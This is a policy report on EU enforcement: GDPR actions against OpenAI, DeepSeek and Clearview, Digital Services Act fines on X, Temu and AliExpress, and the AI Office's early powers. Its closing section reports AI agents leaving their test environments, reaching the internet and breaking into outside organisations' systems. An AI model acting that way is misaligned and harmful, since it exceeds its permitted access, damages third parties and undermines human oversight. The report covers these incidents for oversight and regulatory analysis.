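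The ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum considers the company effectively excluded from the Italian market. OpenAI changed its product to return, while DeepSeek apparently preferred to stay out. An order to stop can thus protect people in the territory even when the company does not cooperate, but it changes the company's behavior only if the company wants to come back.

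The DPC has also obtained quick results this way in two cases, neither of which involved a fine. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. Meta had paused similar plans in June 2024 after talks with the DPC, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object.

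Restricting a service quickly is risky. A company that wins an appeal against a fine gets its money or guarantee back, but neither the company nor its users can recover months of lost service. Courts may therefore also suspend an order, as the Irish courts did for TikTok. The GDPR limits the risk by allowing authorities other than the lead authority to adopt urgent measures for at most three months. The Garante could therefore in principle restrict ChatGPT again despite the Rome ruling, but only if it could show urgency.

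Fines have continued alongside these orders. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Among other problems, it found that the company protected minors poorly and was late to appoint an EU representative. The fine seems too small to deter a larger developer.

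### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview collects photographs of faces from the web and lets police forces and other government clients search them. Activist groups complained to the authorities of five countries in May 2021, when the company was already claiming that it did not operate in the EU, according to Fortune (2021). The table lists the penalties that followed.

| Authority | Date announced | Amount |
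|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview has not paid the EU fines, according to the privacy group noyb in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The British fine is still in litigation. Three of the penalties were €20 million each, the GDPR's maximum for companies with annual turnover of €500 million or less. France escalated as the enforcement pyramid theory recommends. It issued a formal order, then a fine, then a further penalty when Clearview ignored the order, but this only increased the company's unpaid debt.

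### Why a company can ignore a foreign fine

An authority collects an unpaid fine through the courts of its own country, or of other countries that have agreed to help. These courts can seize the company's bank accounts, property or money that local customers owe it. If an American company has none of these in Europe, the authority would need an American court to enforce the fine. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, and the model statutes that most US states follow on foreign money judgments exclude fines and penalties.

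A company that could avoid paying a fine may still pay it to keep doing business in the territory. If it considers only money, it will pay when the fine is smaller than the assets the regulator can reach plus the present value of its future profits there. For Clearview, both the reachable assets and the future profits in the EU are close to zero.

The hypothetical developer from the start of this report earned a fifth of its €30 billion turnover in the EU. At a 5 percent profit margin, it makes €300 million a year there. Ten years of such profits are worth about €1.8 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent, so it would pay the maximum fine of €900 million even if it had no European assets. If its European profit were only €100 million a year, ten years of it would be worth about €614 million. The developer would then do better to leave the EU than to pay, and raising the maximum fine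 would have no further effect on it.

### The British case

Clearview has fought the British fine in court. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection authority, had no power to impose it. The tribunal accepted that the law can reach foreign companies that handle data about people in Britain, but held that Clearview's activities fell outside the law's subject matter, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling, confirming the Commissioner's power to act, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

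Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work is closely enough related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. Rijo relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. On that account, a finding that Clearview itself monitors people would end the appeal.

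The court had not published a judgment by early December. More than four years after the fine, no British tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law. If the Commissioner wins, that question goes back to the lower tribunal, so payment before 2028 looks unlikely.

Clearview is spending money to contest a fine that it could ignore, but the Commissioner also ordered it to delete British residents' data. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that a deletion order could end its business. Clearview may also fear that a defeat would encourage courts elsewhere. Such a case takes up the time of the regulator's staff, who could be working on others. In *London calling*, the law firm Slaughter and May says it is unsurprising that the Commissioner has recently settled cases to avoid appeals on this scale.

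### Reaching the managers

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows member states to create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches. noyb points out that prosecutors could then use EU-wide procedures and pursue executives personally, which would put the executives at risk if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch authority had said a year earlier that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors liable.

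Criminal prosecution could work where fines have failed, because an executive who cannot safely visit Europe is personally affected even if the company has no assets there. But Austrian prosecutors first have to take up the complaint and show that particular people committed a crime. Extradition from the United States seems unlikely, so the threat would mostly matter to managers who want to travel to Europe.

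American courts can reach Clearview's assets, but they have not obtained much from it either. In a US class action over the same kind of photo collection, Clearview agreed to a settlement that would have given claimants a stake in the company instead of cash. An appeals court vacated the settlement in July 2026, partly because it offered some claimants so little, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview may be unable to pay €100 million, in which case even a cooperative foreign court could collect only part of it.

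### Which frontier developers resemble Clearview

OpenAI and Clearview seem to have responded differently mostly because OpenAI depended more on the European market than Clearview did. Careful legal work determines whether a fine survives a court challenge, but a regulator can collect it only if the company has assets in the territory or wants to stay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all sell to Europeans, and most have substantial operations in the EU. Mistral is French and can hardly leave. All of these developers depend on the European market as OpenAI did in 2023, so an order that threatened their European sales would probably get their attention within days.

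DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, is closer to Clearview. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an establishment in one EU country shortly before the first fine and force the authorities elsewhere to hand their cases to that country. This should not work under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises those models for the whole EU. Chinese developers also differ in how much they have at stake in Europe. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, could lose its European cloud business, while the start-up Moonshot seems to have much less to lose.

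Downloadable models are harder to control whatever the developer's nationality. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it cannot recall the copies even if ordered to. An authority can still act against the European companies that host the model and the app stores that distribute services based on it. These companies are likely to obey because they have assets and customers within the authority's reach. They can stop offering the model, but they cannot carry out a safety evaluation that the developer skipped before release, and anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them in private.

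Withdrawing a product from a market also does less for AI safety than for data protection. When OpenAI blocked Italian users, it stopped collecting new data from them through ChatGPT. If a developer withdrew a dangerous model from the EU but kept offering it elsewhere, someone abroad could still use it for a cyberattack on a European hospital. The AI Office's power to restrict a model in the EU is therefore most useful against a developer that would rather fix the model than lose its European customers.

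## The Digital Services Act: the European Commission as direct enforcer

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. National authorities supervise most platforms, but the European Commission enforces the law against the largest ones. The AI Act gives the Commission the same role for general-purpose models, which makes the DSA the closest institutional precedent for the AI Office.

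By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA: X, Temu and AliExpress. It issued each fine 19 to 28 months after opening formal proceedings, which is faster than the Irish data protection authority has been in most of its big cases. But X is the only American company of the three, and the Commission has been investigating Meta for more than two and a half years without a final decision.

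### Powers and money

The Commission designates a service as "very large" when about 10 percent of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, uses it every month (Peers, 2026). The duties for these services began in August 2023 (European Commission, 2025). The central duty, which resembles the AI Act's duty on systemic risk, requires each platform to assess the dangers its service creates, such as the spread of illegal products, and take measures to reduce them.

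A case usually starts with requests for information. The Commission then opens formal proceedings and issues preliminary findings, which the company can answer. It can end the case with a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding. A company that breaks a binding commitment can be fined for that alone.

The platforms pay for this supervision. In 2025 the Commission was aiming for a DSA team of about 200 people. The DSA lets the Commission charge each platform a yearly fee of up to 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct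 the mistake. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no such fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the general EU budget.

One frontier developer now falls under both laws. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply four months later.

### The first fine: X

The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, on 18 December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million for three breaches. According to Kroet, the fine comprised €45 million for selling blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts were verified, €40 million for denying researchers access to public data, and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements.

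The €120 million fine on X was well below the legal maximum, according to Kroet. It would be the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. SpaceDaily reports that the Commission could have based the fine on Musk's entire business empire, including Tesla, which would have raised the maximum to billions. According to Eunews (2025), officials replied that the DSA provides for "proportional fines" rather than percentages of turnover, and that they had considered how serious the breaches were and how long they had lasted. An AI developer that expects the same approach will set F, the fine in the expected-penalty formula, well below the legal maximum.

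X appealed to the General Court in February 2026, but the decision still required it to pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee until its appeals were over, according to Alaphilippe's *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026). X had done one or the other by mid-March, but accounts differ on which. A Commission spokesman confirmed that X had paid, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026), but Alaphilippe wrote later that month that the Commission would not say which option X had chosen. Either way, the money is much safer than the billions that Ireland is waiting for. If X chose a guarantee at 1 percent a year (the figure assumed earlier for OpenAI), the appeal costs it about €1.2 million a year plus legal fees. A final ruling before 2028 looks unlikely, since the losing side can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

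The fine also produced changes that two years of proceedings had not. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that X agreed in March 2026 to alter its verification system in the EU. By July the checkmark identified users as "premium" rather than "verified". X also offered to improve its advertising archive and give researchers free access to public data.

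The national authorities, which advise the Commission through a joint board, found this plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. So the Commission will not know until 2027, more than three years after it opened the case, whether X has fixed these breaches.

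All three breaches are fairly easy for an official to check. The rest of the 2023 investigation, including the harder question of disinformation, was still unfinished in July, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

### Grok and the missing risk assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, and it was still open on 3 December. The Commission has announced no preliminary findings.

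Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X submitted under the DSA. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, although it had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because the chatbot is either part of X or a closely related system. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their risk assessments at will.

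If X did this on purpose, it is a low-effort form of strategic noncompliance, in which a company submits its report on time but omits its most dangerous product. A frontier developer could do the same by leaving out a model it uses only internally or by defining narrowly what counts as part of a model. The Commission should find an omission easier to prove than a poor analysis, because it only has to show that the law covered the missing product. Ten months without preliminary findings is therefore not a good sign, though the investigation also covers X's recommendation systems, which may explain the delay.

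### Commitments and larger fines

The European Commission publishes a dated list of its steps against each platform. The table compares the main cases and covers Meta up to early December 2026.

| Case | Proceedings opened | First preliminary findings | Result | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
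| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 1 year 7 months |
| TikTok, advertising archive | February 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, December 2025 | 1 year 10 months |
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | almost 2 years |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Meta | April 2024 | October 2025 | None yet | 2 years 7 months so far |

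The Commission got its fastest result by threatening to suspend a feature. TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, launched in France and Spain in April 2024. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to impose interim measures suspending the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended the rewards itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Italy's order against ChatGPT also worked within days.

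TikTok offered commitments after the Commission's preliminary findings on its advertising archive, and the Commission accepted them on the day it fined X, partly over the same duty. The legal scholar Matthias Kettemann calls TikTok's decision to back down "the ideal scenario" in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. The two outcomes fit the enforcement pyramid, because the company that cooperated avoided a fine. But as is usual with settlements, the company pays nothing for its past conduct and the Commission sets no precedent.

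AliExpress, the marketplace owned by Alibaba, was fined despite making commitments to the Commission. In June 2025 the Commission accepted its commitments on some issues but, on the same day, issued preliminary findings that it was doing too little against illegal products. Thirteen months later the Commission fined it €550 million, the largest fine yet under the DSA. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the improvements it had made (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Other companies may conclude that cooperation benefits them less than they hoped, or that partial cooperation is not enough, which is closer to what the Commission would want.

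The AliExpress and Temu fines matter for AI because they penalize failure to assess and reduce risk adequately, and the AI Act imposes a similarly vague duty. The German privacy study raised the concern that authorities would penalize missing documents but not poor ones. In these cases, however, the Commission imposed its largest fines for poor risk management. The courts could still overturn the fines, and an appeal by Alibaba could settle questions that also matter to frontier AI developers.

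### Faster than the national authorities?

The three DSA fines came an average of about two years after proceedings opened, while most of the large Irish data protection cases took from two years and eight months to almost seven years. So central enforcement looks faster. It also avoids the problem that ended Italy's case against OpenAI, because a company cannot move to another regulator by opening an office in Dublin.

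The advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest. The average leaves out the cases that are still open, which are likely to be the slow ones. The Commission opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings on the app's addictive design until two years later. Its findings that the video feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of harmful content followed in November 2026. The Commission had questioned X and AliExpress before it opened proceedings, so the count leaves out part of the work. A national authority can also move faster than the Commission when the breach is simple and the priority is clear. France's data protection authority took only nine months to fine Google over cookies in 2020.

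Courts in the member states have sometimes been quicker too. Alaphilippe points to cases in the Netherlands, where the campaign group Bits of Freedom won Instagram users a feed that does not rely on profiling, and in Germany, where Democracy Reporting International obtained access to X's data. Both plaintiffs relied on the DSA without having to wait for the Commission.

Early expectations about timing were also too optimistic. In July 2024 Kroet wrote that preliminary findings against Meta, AliExpress and TikTok could follow later that year. The Commission issued them in 2025, against TikTok in May, AliExpress in June and Meta in October.

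### Pressure from Washington

The US government has attacked the DSA as censorship. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Vice-President Vance criticised the X fine before the Commission announced it. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA.

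In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes an official who accused the Commission of pursuing American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The argument is weak for X, which has an Irish subsidiary and reports 115 million monthly users in the EU, but it may carry more weight for the American parent company.

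The Commission denies that any of this affects its decisions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" and that a DSA case would not change trade relations with Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said of the fine on X that the Commission was not there "to impose the highest fines".

Some evidence suggests that the pressure had an effect. The Commission took 17 months from preliminary findings to fine X, compared with 13 for AliExpress and 10 for Temu, both Chinese-owned. The X fine was much smaller than the other two and, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), lower than expected. Although it was the first DSA fine, the Commission announced it in a press release on a Friday afternoon, without an appearance by its president. The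 Commission had still not published the decision at the end of March 2026, when Alaphilippe complained that readers had to rely on a copy released by the US House of Representatives. The Commission had told his organisation that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.

Each of these facts has another possible explanation. The X decision was the first of its kind, so officials had reason to be slow and careful. Illegal and unsafe goods may be more serious than a poor advertising archive, and Alibaba is much bigger than X. The delays that were wrongly predicted in 2024 also affected Chinese companies and began before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

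The Commission has also kept acting against American companies. It opened the Grok investigation about a month after the visa restrictions, and between October 2025 and December 2026 it issued four sets of preliminary findings against Meta. US pressure probably made the Commission more cautious about the size and publicity of the X fine. There is weaker evidence that the pressure delayed cases, and none that it stopped one. A final decision on Meta would be a better test of the pressure's effect, because Meta has far more revenue than X and a fine could be much larger.

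The low profile is a drawback in itself, even if the sanction was sound. Every frontier developer surely knew about the X fine, but for months their lawyers had no official text explaining the Commission's reasoning.

### Does an open investigation change conduct?

Defenders of the Commission can argue that it does not need many fines, because companies change their behaviour once it opens proceedings. TikTok withdrew its rewards scheme and improved its advertising archive without a fine, and AliExpress made commitments 15 months into its case. In a 2025 answer to a European Parliament question, Virkkunen said the Commission's action had been "swift and decisive", and she counted requests for information and orders to keep documents as part of it.

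The cases against Meta and X suggest the opposite. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that it had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified this risk, yet it remained "largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). X had been under investigation for two years when Grok began producing the images, and the abuse continued within weeks of X's first fine. Even the AliExpress fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, more than a year after the investigation began.

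Much of the difference is probably due to how much the company stands to lose by complying. TikTok's rewards scheme was new and ran in two countries, so TikTok could drop it with little loss. Its endless feed is the core of the product. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when the Commission issued preliminary findings against the feed's addictive design in February 2026, TikTok called them "categorically false" and promised to fight them by every available means. Meta likewise earns money from advertisements, including fraudulent ones until it removes them.

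An open investigation may be enough to get a frontier developer to run an extra evaluation or write a clearer document, because these cost it little. Delaying the release of its best model would cost it much more. Judging by the DSA's record, the Commission would need to threaten interim measures or a large fine to get such a delay.

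## The EU AI Office's first use of its powers over AI models

The AI Office has been able to investigate and punish developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests three weeks later. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests.

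### From information requests to fines

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation a developer must keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

If documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details. The Office can ask for the source code, the weights, the systems that host the model and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer that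 could watch the tests would learn which dangers the Office looks for and could prepare its next model accordingly.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, from better documentation up to withdrawing a model from the market, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. As under the DSA, a developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

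The order of the articles does not quite match the enforcement pyramid, because Article 93 includes the harshest measure of all.

| Step | Place on the pyramid | When the Commission can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with the developer | Persuasion, at the base | At any time |
| Information request (Article 91) | Formal demand | When it needs information to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Inspection | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
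| Measures to comply or reduce risk (Article 93) | Corrective order | For safety measures, after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Financial penalty | After an intentional or negligent breach |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Exclusion from the market, at the top | When "necessary and appropriate" |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine for model developers of 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, denying access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. Published accounts give different figures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that ignore an information request or deny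 access to a model. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions fines of up to 7 percent, which is the Act's maximum for banned uses of AI.

A lower maximum fine for withholding information would have given developers a reason to withhold evidence of a breach. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €30 billion would have risked at most €300 million by withholding a document, and up to €900 million by handing over one that proved a breach. Under the actual text, the maximum is €900 million in both cases. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it would probably fine a late reply much less than a dangerous release. But a refusal to provide information is far easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

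Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, like the €100,000 a day that France threatened to charge Google over cookies. The article sets no rate or ceiling for them, so it is unclear whether the Commission can use them against model developers.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. This limit should make it a little harder for developers to slow a case with paperwork, as companies could in Ireland. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, so a developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting.

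The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on appeal. To impose one, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. After the Amazon ruling in Luxembourg, the Commission has good reason to document its evidence of this carefully.

### A gap in the powers, and a shortcut

Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. It does not mention Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk. Before requiring safety measures, the Office must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 or accept commitments from it. But on a literal reading, it can't simply order a developer to redo a poor risk assessment, the natural step between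 a warning and a fine.

In an emergency, the Commission can skip most of the pyramid. The July regulation lets it take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

The legal basis for interim measures may be open to challenge. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention them, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation that is meant to set procedure. A developer facing an interim ban could argue that the Commission used the wrong kind of legal act, the same flaw the General Court found in the DSA's supervisory fees. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only settles the timing.

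### A year of duties without sanctions

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. From August 2025, developers had to tell the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and mitigate its risks. The Commission could ask questions but could not compel answers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from independent scientists in the meantime. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, recalls "very cooperative" supervision during this period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

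In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for companies, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice". In these dialogues, Office staff and a developer discuss the developer's methods for assessing and reducing risk. The Commission writes that it will continue them and, if anything, intensify them, and that it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

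For the first year the Office relied on persuasion without a credible threat, and the results were mixed. Most developers of the most advanced models signed the Code of Practice. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had provided only sketchy information or none by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

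After the GDPR took effect, German firms at least met the duty that an official could easily check. By contrast, many AI companies did not publish the required summary of their training data, even though anyone can see whether a company has done so. This suggests that the year without sanctions weakened compliance. But training data is a special case, because a detailed summary could help copyright owners sue, so developers have an unusually strong reason to keep it vague.

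### Signing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

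Signatories to the Code get some protection in return. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, the Commission places more trust in them, while other developers can expect more information requests and have to provide more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

This resembles Harrington's watch list, except that the Commission starts with whether a developer signed the Code rather than with its record. A company can sign and still test its models badly. The first publicly reported cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, so signing evidently does not protect a developer once something has gone visibly wrong.

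### Staff and money

Without technical staff, the Office could do little more than talk. In June 2026 it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits the first cases. In July, a Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145.

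Those two teams have 72 people between them. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the Office in the EU's 2027 budget. If the Office gets all 38 and assigns them to the two teams, the teams will have 110 people, 50 short of the recommended minimum. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200.

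The Office has also had trouble filling its existing posts. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. By July 2026 its staff had grown by only about 20.

Pay is one reason the Office struggles to hire. Its job advertisements offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Mätzler notes that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. Applications for that post had closed in December 2024.

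The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, has hired much faster than the AI Office. The table uses Transformer's figures for the institute and the latest figures for the Office's staff.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | 38 in the safety team | About 90 technical staff |
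| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Almost any, for many technical posts |
| Law to enforce | AI Act | None |

The funding figures may not cover the same period, so the comparison is rough. The institute's job is also easier in one respect, because it can focus on studying models and does not need evidence that would hold up in court. Its founders freed it from much of the civil service bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The EU could copy some of that freedom by relaxing the nationality rule for technical posts, though this would not close the gap with private salaries.

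Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to systemic risks, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate models. However, under the July regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model developer in the previous 12 months. People who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the companies that build them. The rule therefore protects independence but shrinks a pool of evaluators that Christoph already considers small.

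Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that has called for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. By Kleiman's reasoning, the Office should also announce the order in which it will pursue them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said that consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice. The amendments were part of the Act by late July 2026.

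The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate child abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown.

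The Omnibus did not change when the Office's powers over general-purpose models begin, but it gave the Office more to do. As Christoph described the proposal in May, the Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms. That would cover ChatGPT and probably Grok. In August the Office opened a complaint tool for matters under its exclusive supervision, which suggests that this part of the proposal survived the negotiations. Complaints about chatbots will far outnumber alerts about frontier models and could crowd out the Office's own investigations, as complaints did at some data protection authorities.

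A frontier developer could conclude from the Omnibus either that the EU gives in to pressure or that it resists it. Companies complained that some rules were hard to apply, and legislators delayed those rules by more than a year. But legislators kept the date for model developers, although the US government was attacking the EU's digital laws at the time. In July President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. I give more weight to the date that legislators kept, because it applied to the companies Washington was defending.

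### The first information requests

The Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers of advanced models did not receive these requests because the Office was already in close contact with them.

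The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the training data summary or had not answered informal questions. With these companies, the Office moved up the enforcement pyramid to a formal request after persuasion had failed.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a further request. Article 101 does not mention this extra step, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

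The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool to help it learn about breaches and, at the end of July, a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool is probably more useful for safety, because a developer's own engineers know which tests it skipped, while companies that build on its model depend on the developer and rarely see its internal tests.

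Touzet thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will probably "set the tone for years". By that standard the Office started well, because it used its lowest formal power within three weeks and did not wait for a new incident, but it has not yet shown that it will use its higher powers.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google described a similar incident in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed login details and entered the systems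 of three real companies.

OpenAI's disclosure came days before the Office gained its powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company's blog post, Yicai reports. Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called Europe's response "silence".

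Both companies then gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. That day, Virkkunen told the panel that the Office was asking developers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of.

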